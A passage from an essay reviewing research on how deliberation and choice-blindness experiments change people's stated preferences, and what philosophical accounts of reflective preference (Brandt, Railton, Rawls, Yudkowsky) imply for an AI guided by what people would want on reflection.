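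Other evidence is mixed on whether values change before or after a decision. Brain activity during a choice predicts how far apart the ratings of the chosen and rejected options will later move, which suggests that the change happens early. Yet stimulating parts of the frontal cortex after the choice can reduce this spread, perhaps because dissonance reduction happens then, or perhaps because the stimulation disturbs a change that has already happened. One study found a spread only for choices that people could remember, which fits the idea that they adjust their liking afterwards. But patients with amnesia, who had severe trouble remembering their choices, showed a normal spread.

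Blind choices are more informative because people can't compare options they haven't seen, so any change in value must come after the choice. Lee and Daunizeau note that the change in the blind-choice experiment by Sharot and colleagues was about 0.07 points, compared with 0.38 after ordinary choices in another of the group's studies and 0.11 when the choice came last. This suggests that what happens after a choice contributes only a little to the change. The blind-choice result could be an underestimate, since people may feel less dissonance about rejecting something they never properly considered. Lee and Daunizeau accept that values may shift both before and after a choice.

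### Ratings taken during the choice

Lee and Holyoak looked for the change more directly by asking people to rate snacks while choosing between them. The 178 participants rated 100 snacks on a 100-point scale, chose one snack from each of 50 pairs, and then rated all the snacks again. One group chose by clicking on the snack they preferred. A second group rated the two snacks side by side on sliders before clicking. A third only rated them on the sliders, and those ratings counted as the choice.

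| How people chose | Spread by the time of the choice | Spread in the final ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | – | 2.1 |
| Rated both, then clicked | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Rated both, with no click on a snack | 6.5 | 2.2 |

The ratings of the options moved apart before people reported a choice, then moved partly back together afterward. This is hard to explain if the change begins after the choice. A larger gap between the ratings at the time of choosing also went with faster and more confident decisions, as we would expect if the gap helped people decide.

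The 6.5 is probably too high. When the higher slider rating determines the choice, a snack accidentally rated too high is also more likely to count as chosen, and that error disappears from the final ratings. The 4.0 is more trustworthy because people chose separately, although they may still have exaggerated the difference on the sliders. Lee and Holyoak also report that choices with a larger early spread lost more of it later, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.43. But the rating made during the choice is added when calculating the early change and subtracted when calculating the later one, so random error in that rating could by itself produce a correlation as strong as about −0.5.

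Lee and Holyoak had no group that chose last. They relied on simulations instead, and concluded that noise could not fully explain their results. They acknowledge that people might have made up their minds silently and then set the sliders to match. Tracking where people look could help detect this, since someone who turns to the sliders only at the end has probably already decided.

### Discovering a preference or manufacturing one

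If value refinement is right, deliberation can help people discover what they like. For example, a student choosing between posters looks at one again, notices that she loves the colours, and takes it. In a coherence shift, she rates the colours more highly because she already favours the poster, so deliberation brings her ratings into line with that early preference. In both cases, her ratings of the posters move further apart before she commits, and she may feel equally confident in her choice.

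Lee and Holyoak think people may exaggerate the difference between options while choosing, and that the change remaining afterwards may be genuine refinement. This is plausible, but a change that lasts a few minutes longer isn't necessarily more accurate. Both snack experiments found that people's second ratings matched their choices better than their first ratings did. That isn't enough to show refinement either, because the match would also improve if people simply adjusted their ratings to agree with their choices.

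A better test would randomly give one option an early lead, for instance by presenting its best attribute first, and measure whether ratings of unrelated attributes shift in its favour. Suppose people learn that a flat with a balcony is on a pleasant street. The street gives them no reason to care more about balconies, so if they then rate balconies more highly, the early lead is causing the shift. Researchers would need to collect these ratings without first asking which flat people prefer. They could also check whether further thought sometimes erases an early lead, as it should if people are refining their values without bias, or nearly always extends it.

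Another test would compare each rating with how much people enjoy the item later. If deliberation uncovers a preference, the ratings people give after deliberating should predict their enjoyment better than the ratings they gave before. A control group that rates everything twice without choosing would show how much of the improvement comes from practice.

Even a clear coherence shift would not prove that someone had chosen badly. In a 2022 study by Glickman, Moran and Usher, cited by Lee and Holyoak, the best-fitting model gave extra weight to evidence that agreed with the evidence just before it. This distortion made choices more accurate, possibly because it reduced random noise in how the brain weighs evidence.

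## Choice blindness: defending a choice one did not make

In the blind-choice experiments, people believed they had picked something when there was nothing to pick from. Researchers can also let someone make a real choice and then hand her the wrong thing. Suppose the student picks the Monet, but the experimenter gives her the cat poster and asks why she prefers it. If she doesn't point out the switch, psychologists call this choice blindness. The experimenter can observe only that she hasn't objected, although the name suggests that she hasn't noticed.

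Accounts of these experiments often fail to separate three claims: that people don't notice the swap, that they confabulate reasons for the choice, and that they come to prefer what they received. One of these can be true without the others. The student might notice the cat, assume the experimenter mixed up the posters, and politely say something nice about it. Or she might be completely fooled and still choose the Monet the next day.

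### Swapped photographs

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the first of these experiments. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. The experimenter held up each pair on two cards, and the participant pointed at the face they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each card. He laid the cards face down and slid the card hidden behind the chosen one across the table, covering the chosen card with his sleeve. The participant then picked up the face they had rejected and explained why they had chosen it.

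People reported 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) on the spot. That figure is a share of swaps, though some later papers give it as the share of people who noticed. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then revealed the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped faces. Counting every possible sign of noticing raised the total to 26%. If the researchers had stopped after asking whether anything had seemed odd, they would have recorded only one more swap than the original 46.

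People who had unlimited time for each choice reported more swaps than those who had two or five seconds. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they reported no more than 27% of swaps on the spot. The similarity of the two faces made no difference overall. In an earlier computer version with 18 people, an eye tracker showed that they looked at the faces both before and after choosing, yet they missed 63% of the swaps. Of the people in the card experiment who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap.

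### Jam, morals and politics

Strangers' faces are hard to remember, so the Lund University group that ran the experiment then tested more familiar things. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a stand in a supermarket and asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams by taste and two teas by smell. Each jar was two containers glued together at the bottom, with a lid at each end and a different jam in each half. After each tasting, an experimenter closed the jar and put it back upside down. When the shopper tasted her favourite again, she got the other jam. The experimenters swapped either the jams or the teas for each shopper, but not both.

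Shoppers noticed about a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed fewer than half. The count includes even people who said only that the second taste was stronger or sweeter, without realising it was a different jam.

Hall and colleagues promised half of the shoppers the jam or tea they chose as a gift, expecting this to make them pay more attention. The promise made no difference for jam, and for tea the shoppers who were promised a gift noticed fewer swaps (20%, compared with 46%). They suggest that a gift may make people less willing to complain, or that people without a gift claimed to have noticed more than they had. If either is right, the detection rate partly depends on what people are willing to say.

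Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a different trick on 160 people walking through a park. Participants rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about current issues, such as government surveillance of email. On the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper carried some of the statements and hid their opposites. When a participant folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, leaving the opposite statements beside her original ratings. A person who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to read emails now seemed to agree that it should be permitted to. The experimenter then asked her to read the statement aloud and explain her answer.

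Each participant discussed two reversed statements, and 69% accepted at least one. The reversals they missed moved their stated position by 4.4 points on average. Participants missed 31% of the reversals even when their original answer had been a 1 or a 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked people during a Swedish general election how they intended to vote and what they thought about issues that divided the left and right coalitions. They then used sleight of hand to replace people's answers with ones that put them in the opposite camp. In 2025, researchers extended the method to religious attitudes and found that religious participants were no less likely than atheists to notice the changes.

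| What people judged | How the researchers swapped it | Reported at once | Noticed by any measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Hidden second card | 13% | 26% |
| Jam | Jar with two ends | 14% | 33% |
| Tea | Jar with two ends | 14% | 32% |
| Moral principles | Slip of paper that peeled off | 34% | 44% |
| Current moral issues | Slip of paper that peeled off | 49% | 50% |
| Election issues | Altered answers | – | At most 22% |

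The percentages are shares of swaps. They aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used somewhat different rules for what counted as noticing.

### Noticing without saying so

In 2006, the psychologists Moore and Haggard pointed out that participants might notice a swap and keep quiet, which is called covert detection. A participant may doubt her memory or not want to accuse the experimenter of a mistake.

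Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for covert detection in 64 people at the University of Tübingen. Forty-one chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the other 23 between black-and-white photographs of women's faces. Each person made 30 choices, and the computer swapped eight of them. It showed the picture for five seconds before the person had to explain the choice, while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, the researchers told people about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

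| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at once | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps picked out afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Swaps neither reported nor picked out | 7% | 26% |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly picked out | 3% | 9% |

Ten of the people who saw colour photographs never mentioned a swap during the experiment, but afterwards they picked out an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps, about as many as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of the people who reported only some of the swaps said they had at first blamed themselves for pressing the wrong key.

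Pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, whether or not people reported the swap at the time. The evidence is less clear for swaps that people neither reported nor picked out later. With colour photographs, only 11 people had usable data for such swaps, from 16 trials. Their pupils widened by an estimated 0.25 standardised units (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.61), which is compatible both with no effect and with an effect as large as that for reported swaps. With faces, pupils did widen after these swaps (0.53, interval 0.13 to 0.92). Those people may have noticed the swaps and then forgotten them, or pupils may respond to a mismatch that the person isn't aware of.

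The Lund group once used pupil dilation as evidence that people were unaware of swaps they did not report. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) cited unpublished recordings in which pupils widened only after swaps that people noticed. But according to Grassi and colleagues, a 2023 paper from the Lund group reports that pupils also widened after unreported swaps, though less than after reported ones. The group attributes this to mental effort and still thinks that people were unaware of the swaps. This explanation is possible, but the pupil data no longer favour the view that people were unaware.

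The Tübingen experiments also have weaknesses. Eight swaps in 30 choices give people many chances to notice, and people reported more of them as the experiment went on. Only 10 of the 41 people who saw colour photographs reported the first swap, but 31 identified it afterwards. Grassi and colleagues take this gap as evidence that people noticed the swap but didn't say so, but some of it may be hindsight. A person who has just learned about the swaps may remember talking about a beach, see that she prefers the mountain beside it, and infer that the computer swapped them. The people who saw colour photographs were also guessing which picture had scored higher in a competition, which isn't quite the same as saying which they preferred.

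Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had silently noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they didn't report (135 of 206), but the rate differed between their two experiments. People later picked out 83% of the unreported swaps of colour photographs but only 29% of the unreported swaps of faces, and some of those were probably lucky guesses. The 2005 experiment used unfamiliar faces. So the Tübingen results are strong evidence that people notice swaps of memorable pictures without reporting them, but when the pictures are faces, people may often fail to notice the swap.

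The Lund group doesn't seem to have answered these experiments yet. It did reply to Moore and Haggard in Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, and it has returned to the objection in most of its later papers. In the supermarket study, the group argues that shoppers had no reason to be shy about saying a jam tasted different the second time. The researchers also explained the trick before asking shoppers whether they had noticed it, so those who wanted to save face had a reason to say yes. Many participants seemed astonished. Shoppers who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as shoppers whose jar had not been switched.

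The face-saving argument is a good one, because wanting to save face gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they noticed. Astonishment is weaker evidence, because a shopper could have thought the jam tasted wrong and still be amazed to see a jar that opens at both ends. The confidence result may not generalise. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), a study of political opinions in Argentina, found that people were less confident in swapped answers even when they had not reported the swap.

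### How the experimenter affects what people report

If people stay silent because they trust the experimenter more than their own memory, they should speak up more when the experimenter seems unreliable. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 77, 41 and 442 people, reported in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025). Each experiment used 15 pairs of faces on a screen and three swaps.

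In the first experiment, a fake Windows error interrupted the task after the first swap. An actor playing the researcher then either fixed the problem confidently or admitted that he didn't really know how. At the next swap, 44% of those who had met the incompetent researcher reported the swap, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of a group who saw no error. By the last swap, the differences were no longer significant.

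In the second experiment, the actor pretended to be another participant in the waiting room and either praised or criticized the laboratory. A quarter of the people who heard the criticism reported the first swap, and nobody who heard the praise did. The online experiment used only a welcome message that made the researchers sound experienced or inexperienced. The message had a small effect on reports of the first swap (one-sided *p* = 0.037) and none on reports of the later ones.

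Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a noisy feeling that something is wrong, and that a person reports it only if the feeling passes some threshold. If *m* is the average strength of the feeling and *t* is the threshold, both measured in units of the random variation, the chance of a report is

1 − Φ(*t* − *m*),

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Suppose that *m* is 1 after a swap and 0 after an ordinary choice.

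| Threshold | Swaps reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 1.75 | 23% | 4.0% |

The lower threshold increases reports by almost half, although people are no better at sensing swaps. It also produces more false alarms, where someone reports a swap that didn't happen. In the online experiment, false alarms rose from 2.4% with the experienced researchers to 3.9% with the inexperienced ones. They hardly differed after the Windows error (1.5% and 2.2%), so people who had seen a researcher fumble may have started looking more carefully as well as speaking up more readily. With about 26 people in each group, the evidence for this is weak.

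Reluctance to complain probably can't fully explain why people report so few swaps. In the first two experiments, people explained each choice by clicking a button, and one option was "I chose the other card". Nobody had to interrupt or contradict an experimenter, yet in the first experiment people used that button for only about one swap in five. Marchant and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Gabriel Vogel and members of the Lund group. According to its title, people still fail to notice false outcomes when detecting them is the explicit task. This is stronger support for real failures to notice than the group expected. In 2005 it wrote that most people would spot the swaps immediately if asked to look for them.

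People notice far more swaps when they know the options or have a stake in them. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps. In another, people noticed almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. So there is good evidence that people miss swaps when they make quick judgments about unfamiliar things, although the published rates exaggerate how often. The moral survey is the best evidence that people can also miss swaps involving things they care about. But a participant in that survey may have seen that the answer was wrong, assumed that she had misread the question, and defended the answer to avoid seeming careless.

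### Reasons for the wrong choice

People usually explained the choice, whatever they had noticed. In the 2005 experiment, judges rated the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between those and the rest. Some people mentioned things that were true only of the face they had been handed. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising a smile when the woman in the photo they were handed wasn't smiling.

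The first kind of explanation is better evidence that people give wrong reasons than Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, which couldn't show that any one shopper's reason was wrong. Here the researchers know which face each person chose, so they can rule out dark hair as the reason someone chose a blonde. But many of the explanations were too general to tie to one face, such as those that mentioned a nose or a personality.

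In the moral survey, three raters read transcripts without knowing the speakers' original answers and judged where each speaker stood. Of the participants, 53% argued against their original view in at least one reversed case, clearly enough that all three raters took them to hold the opposite view. They also argued more forcefully when the false answer was more extreme.

An explanation is confabulation only if the speaker believes it, and a transcript can't show whether they do. Eight of the ten people in Tübingen who never mentioned a swap said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen even though they knew they hadn't chosen it. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two swaps but played along, calmly explaining why she had picked those pictures. It is well established that people can give fluent reasons for a choice they didn't make, but how often they believe those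 reasons depends on how often they really miss the swap.

Johansson and colleagues also mention a "radical reading" of their results, in which people make up their reasons for ordinary choices too. The similarity of the two sets of explanations is weak evidence for this, because a person who remembers why she chose a face and a person who is guessing could easily sound alike, especially when both describe the face in front of them in a sentence or two.

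### Whether people come to prefer what they received

The 2013 face experiment by Johansson and colleagues tested whether a swap changes later choices. Forty people chose one face from each of 15 pairs. For six pairs, they explained their choice and then rated both faces from 1 to 10. In three of these six, the experimenter had swapped the card before they explained their choice. They then chose again from all 15 pairs, without any swaps, and finally rated every face on its own. Because the experimenter decides which choices to swap, this design avoids the artefact that affected the free-choice paradigm.

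| | Not swapped | Swapped, unnoticed | Swapped, noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same face the second time | 93% | 44% | 83% |
| Lead of the originally chosen face, first ratings | 1.49 | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Lead of the originally chosen face, final ratings | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

People stuck with their original choice 57% of the time after a swap, whether or not they noticed it, compared with 93% without a swap. The researchers analysed the 240 choices as if they were independent, although they came from only 40 people, so their *p*-values are too small. But a difference this large would almost certainly survive a stricter analysis.

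The contrast between noticed and unnoticed swaps is harder to interpret, because the experiment did not randomly assign who noticed. Someone who only slightly prefers one face is probably both more likely to miss the swap and more likely to choose differently the next time. The comparison that includes all swaps, noticed or not, doesn't have this problem.

When people didn't notice the swap, the face they had originally chosen lost nearly all of its lead in the final ratings, leaving them roughly indifferent between the two faces on average. It is therefore a little too strong to say that people come to prefer the face they were handed, at least judging by the ratings.

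Johansson and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people had come to like a face simply because they spent longer looking at it. They used two groups of 20. One group went through the usual swaps. The other was openly given either the chosen or the rejected face to look at for ten seconds. Swapping reduced the share of repeated choices from 83% to 62%. Looking at the rejected face instead of the chosen one reduced it from 88% to 78%, which was not a significant drop.

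The researchers conclude that exposure can't be the mechanism, but their data don't rule out a substantial contribution from it. The two drops differ by 12 percentage points (rough 95% confidence interval: −9 to 32). They also found that people repeated their choice less often after a swap than after openly looking at the rejected face (*p* < 0.05). This is some evidence of an effect beyond exposure, though the comparison ignores the groups' different starting points.

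### Political attitudes and how long the change lasts

In the Swedish election study, the researchers combined each person's altered answers into an overall left–right score, then asked the person again how they intended to vote. Intentions shifted in the direction of the altered answers. The researchers asked this second question in the same conversation, right after people had defended the other side's policies and seen a score that placed them on that side. The study shows that stated voting intentions can shift, but not that anyone went on to vote differently.

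Rieznik and colleagues found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves, "at least momentarily", as more open to the competing candidate. Democrats and Republicans were equally susceptible. The effect on voting intentions therefore seems to depend on the setting, and perhaps on how firmly voters have already decided.

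*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) provides the main evidence that the change can last. In two experiments, the first with 140 people, participants stated their opinions on political issues and then received false feedback about some of their answers. When people accepted a false answer as their own, their later answers to the same question shifted towards it, and the shift was still present a week later. Their answers to questions without false feedback did not shift. Members of the team add in Scientific American that attitudes moved further when people had to argue for the false answer.

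A week is much longer than the few minutes in most of these studies. But looking only at the false answers people accepted brings back some of the problem that swapping was supposed to solve. Suppose a voter's real opinion of a tax is 5 on a scale from 1 to 9, but she marks 7 in a hurry. The researchers show her a 3. This is as close to her opinion as the 7 was, so she accepts it. A week later she marks 5, and her answer has moved two points towards the false one although her opinion hasn't changed. Another voter, whose real opinion is 9, also marks 7. She is more likely to object to the 3 and drop out of the comparison. The questions without false feedback can't correct for this, because both voters' answers to those questions stay in the analysis.

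The effect of arguing is less vulnerable to this problem if the researchers chose at random who had to argue and both groups accepted about the same number of false answers. It also fits the tuition-fee replication, in which students who wrote arguments for higher fees became slightly less opposed to them.

Attitudes to a tax may also last longer than preferences for faces. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, the Singapore study mentioned earlier, found no difference in ratings of faces after two weeks. This is perhaps because a person who has argued for a tax can remember her arguments and use them again, but has little to remember about why she found a stranger's face attractive. No single study has compared the two over the same period, so this is speculative.

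The evidence that preferences change is strong for a second choice made within minutes, moderate for political attitudes a week later, and weak for anything beyond that.

### Whether the change can be sincere in someone who noticed

If many people notice the swap but say nothing, some of the later changes may also be politeness. A person who has just praised the wrong face to an experimenter may choose it again to avoid looking inconsistent. Johansson and colleagues reply that noticed swaps had a smaller effect on later choices. But they counted a swap as noticed only if the person admitted it, so people who noticed silently would be in the group counted as not noticing.

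The ratings give a rough idea of how much politeness could matter. Immediately after people explained their choice, an unnoticed swap had reduced the original face's lead by about 2 points compared with no swap. When people rated the faces one at a time at the end, the reduction was 1.1 points. It is harder to keep pretending to have chosen a particular face when rating faces singly, so if the whole effect were pretence, we might expect it to shrink more than it did. But the effect could also have shrunk because a real change in preference was fading.

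Noticing a swap doesn't make a later change insincere, however. A preference is sincere if the person really has it, whether or not she knows what led to it. One Tübingen participant, talking about a swapped picture, said that the two pictures looked similar, "but then this one - it looks more vivid". She later correctly identified it as a swap. She may well have realised it was the wrong picture, looked at it properly for the first time, and decided she liked it.

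Noticing the swap undermines self-perception theory, the explanation of the change that Johansson and colleagues favour, because someone who knows that she didn't choose a face can't take the choice as a sign that she likes it. The researchers preferred this theory to cognitive dissonance partly because the early pupil recordings showed no sign of discomfort after unnoticed swaps, but the later recordings have weakened that argument.

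Some separate evidence suggests that people's beliefs about their choice matter. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants made the opposite mistake and confidently rejected faces they had wanted, because they had used the wrong movement to reach them. Their later preferences changed as well. Participants' silence about a swap can't explain this result, since they openly rejected the right face.

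The Scientific American article offers another explanation for the political studies. People normally defend their opinions against criticism, but they have no reason to resist an opinion they think is already theirs, so they consider its merits more fairly. If this were the only cause, people who knew that the answer wasn't theirs should change much less. A project funded by Fundação Bial, a Portuguese foundation, compared the usual procedure with a version without deception, and found no large difference in how much people's beliefs changed. The researchers propose that people change their minds both because they believe the answer is their own and because they explain it, and that explaining an answer can change a person's mind even when she knows it came from someone else.

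## When a preference changed by thinking counts as a reflective preference

A voter who defends a swapped answer and still agrees with it a week later, and a student who takes the cat poster after writing about it, have both changed their minds partly by thinking. But many people would hesitate to say that either has found out what she really wants. Whether these are reflective preferences depends on how much information and thought is adequate, and philosophers disagree about that.

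### What a person would want on reflection

People can want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. Because of cases like this, philosophers who think a person's good depends on her own attitudes look at the attitudes she would have under better conditions.

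Richard Brandt (1979) counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the desire with the relevant facts.

*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes Brandt as saying that a desire is irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". This standard is unusually neutral because nobody has to judge whether the desire is sensible, but it also means that a craving counts as rational if thinking about the facts would not diminish it.

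Peter Railton's 1986 account deals with a different problem. An informed person may want things for herself that would not suit her uninformed self. For example, someone who knew every poster in the shop by heart might not want any of them. Railton therefore asks what a person would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and reasoning well. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, notes that even leading critics regard this approach as a step in the right direction.

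John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is about principles of justice rather than tastes. In his method, people start from their considered judgments, which they make calmly, confidently and without a personal stake in the answer. They look for principles that fit these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure, and they continue until the two agree. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium.

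In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed that an advanced AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured together. It should then act on these wishes where they agree. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so giving him box A does not really help him.

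Other cases require larger changes to Fred. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the actual person. Fred would accept the point about the box at once, but he might find the wishes of a vastly more intelligent Fred incomprehensible. Yudkowsky warns people helping a friend in everyday life not to go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. He also writes in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* that the proposal is too difficult to be the goal of anyone's first advanced AI.

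Fumagalli defends a less demanding standard based on informed preferences, which people can form using accurate information and careful judgment. Ideal preferences, by contrast, are those people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. The amount of information needed for an informed preference can depend on the choice. Someone choosing a poster, for example, may need little more than a good look at the picture.

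### The argument for trusting reflection

These accounts suggest a simple argument for asking people to think before they tell an AI what they want:

1. AI should be guided by what people would want on reflection.
2. Asking people to reflect approximates this.
3. So answers given after reflection should outrank earlier ones.

The conclusion needs a slightly stronger second premise, that asking people to reflect usually brings their answers closer to what they would ideally want. Even if someone's reflective answer is a fair approximation of what she would ideally want, her first answer could have been a better one.

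The experiments bear on this premise, and the results depend on what people did when they reflected.

| What people did | What happened | Bearing on premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote reasons for liking posters | Chose differently and were less satisfied weeks later | Against |
| Spent longer thinking about cars and flats | Chose about as well as people who were distracted | Little either way |
| Weighed several attributes | Gave less consistent ratings the second time | Weakly against |
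| Saw that a choice broke a rule they accepted | Often changed the choice, though for some rules they did so no more than for absurd ones | In favour, for some rules |
| Considered other versions of a moral case | Were still influenced by order and wording | Against, where people can't see the influence |

Premise 2 is therefore too general. Showing people a specific conflict can help them correct it, but there is little evidence that just telling them to think harder brings them closer to what they would ideally want.

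None of these results directly refutes premise 1, because it is a claim about what ought to guide AI. Five minutes of writing can be a poor guide to what someone would want with much better information and more careful thought. People who call the poster choices mistakes usually rely on something like premise 1, because they give more weight to how the women felt after living with the posters. Rejecting the premise would require a moral argument, for instance that people have a right to get what they actually ask for.

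However, experiments could indirectly cast doubt on premise 1, which assumes that there is something a person would want on reflection. If equally good ways of reflecting led her to different answers, an AI might not be able to work out from the premise what to do.

### Two orders of questions, two stable answers

Suppose a graduate has two job offers, one in her home town and one abroad. She cares about being close to her family and about adventure. The job at home scores 8 for closeness and 3 for adventure, and the job abroad scores 3 and 8. As in the poster example, her rating of each job is a weighted average, with a weight of *w* on closeness and 1 − *w* on adventure.

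She starts with *w* = 0.5, so both jobs score 5.5. A friend suggests two questions: whom would she miss if she left, and what would she be sorry never to have tried? Both are reasonable, and she has no obvious reason to ask one before the other.

If she starts with her family, she decides that people matter more than places. When she then gets to the question of what she would regret never trying, she tells herself that she can travel on holiday. If she starts with that question instead, she decides that such chances rarely come twice, and that she can phone her parents every Sunday.

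Suppose her first answer moves *w* by 0.2. After that, a question favouring the job she is leaning towards also moves *w* by 0.2, but a question favouring the other job moves it by only 0.05. This resembles a coherence shift, in which people's values shift to favour the option already ahead.

| Question asked first | *w* after one question | *w* after both | Job at home | Job abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
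| Whom would she miss? | 0.70 | 0.65 | 6.25 | 4.75 |
| What would she be sorry not to try? | 0.30 | 0.35 | 4.75 | 6.25 |

If she goes over both questions again, in either order, *w* becomes 0.80 in the first row and 0.20 in the second. Thinking more in this way makes her more certain of whichever answer she reached first. The order matters because she discounts whatever comes second. If both questions had always moved *w* by the same amount, she would have returned to 0.5 and remained undecided.

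Under Brandt's account, both preferences may be rational, since each survives repeated exposure to the same facts. If so, choosing either job is rational, and the account provides no basis for ranking one above the other.

Railton would consult a fully informed version of her. Unlike the graduate, that adviser would know that her answer depends on the order of the questions. She might give both questions equal weight, or she might think the order was just part of how she became who she is. If advisers who learned the facts in different orders still disagreed, Railton's account would not give a single answer.

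For Rawls, each answer could belong to a reflective equilibrium. He distinguished a version in which a person only makes her existing views consistent from one in which she also considers the alternatives and all the arguments for them. The second, more demanding version would require her to hear the best case for the other job. But she has already heard much of that case and explained it away, so hearing it again may not be enough. Rawls left open whether there is only one reflective equilibrium.

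Yudkowsky addresses this kind of case most directly. He calls unpredictability in what someone would want "spread", and thinks an AI should respond by leaving options open until people decide. Where there are several stable endpoints, he says the AI should "not try to decide itself" (quoted in GreaterWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*).

Yudkowsky discusses a similar problem with someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help is to work out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences go in a circle. If her answer depends heavily on how someone explains the circle to her, he suggests simpler solutions, such as giving her what she would pick from all three at once, or letting her choose her own toppings.

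So an AI helping the graduate can still follow premise 1, but this means leaving the decision to her rather than treating her latest answer as final. It is unclear how common such cases are. Experiments have shown that the order of questions affects people's answers, but they haven't shown that people who start with different questions would still disagree after much longer reflection.

### Whether there is a definite answer

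The graduate at least knows roughly what the two jobs involve. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the idea of a fully informed judgment about whole lives is "unworkable". To compare lives fairly, a person would need to know what it is like to live each one.

Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* summarises the difficulty. Suppose an adviser lives each possible life in turn. If she remembers the earlier lives, the later ones may feel different to her than to someone who had known nothing else. Being poor after a lifetime of wealth, for example, is different from always having been poor. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may reach conflicting judgments, with no clear way to combine them.

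Gwern replies that the adviser does not have to be infallible. People can rank flavours of ice cream without comparing them perfectly, and a useful adviser might rank lives in the same way. A commenter on the summary adds that some lives may be incomparable, just as a good definition of baldness does not have to settle every borderline case. I find this last reply the most convincing, because an account of what people would want can be useful without ranking every pair of options.

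 Sobel's objection also matters less for small choices, since a student can look at two posters in an afternoon without becoming a different person.

It is harder to say which method of reflection should count. The graduate can't learn from more facts how much weight to give a general principle when it conflicts with a strong feeling about a particular case. She could use the method she now favours, but she may be torn between several, or favour a bad one. She could instead use the method she would favour after reflecting, but that is circular, because whichever method she reflects with may lead her to approve of it. In the example, both versions of her could later conclude that they had started with the right question.

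The best reply is that different methods may agree on a lot, even if not on everything. Suppose a third job scores 2 for both closeness and adventure. Its rating is 2 whatever *w* is, so both versions of the graduate would reject it. She can also reflect in small steps, checking before each one that she is happy to take it. This doesn't guarantee a single answer, but it makes her less likely to end up with values she would now find alien.

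### Whether the answer has authority over the person

Even a definite answer might not matter to the person it is about. According to a review by Norlin (1995), *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Connie Rosati argues that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. To fully understand how a tactless woman's remarks hurt her friends, an adviser would need to empathise with them. If the woman lacks empathy, she may be unmoved by what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary version of her loves it.

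Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. The adviser would have to appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one from the inside, and anyone changeable enough to do that would have no settled personality on which to base a preference for either.

Norlin replies that these objections apply only to accounts that require people to know everything about their options. Rosati might accept an account that requires people to know only what they are capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997) defends the more demanding accounts by arguing that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. On this view, the adviser's sympathy is closer to the tactless woman's own values than it first appears, but only if she wishes she were kinder.

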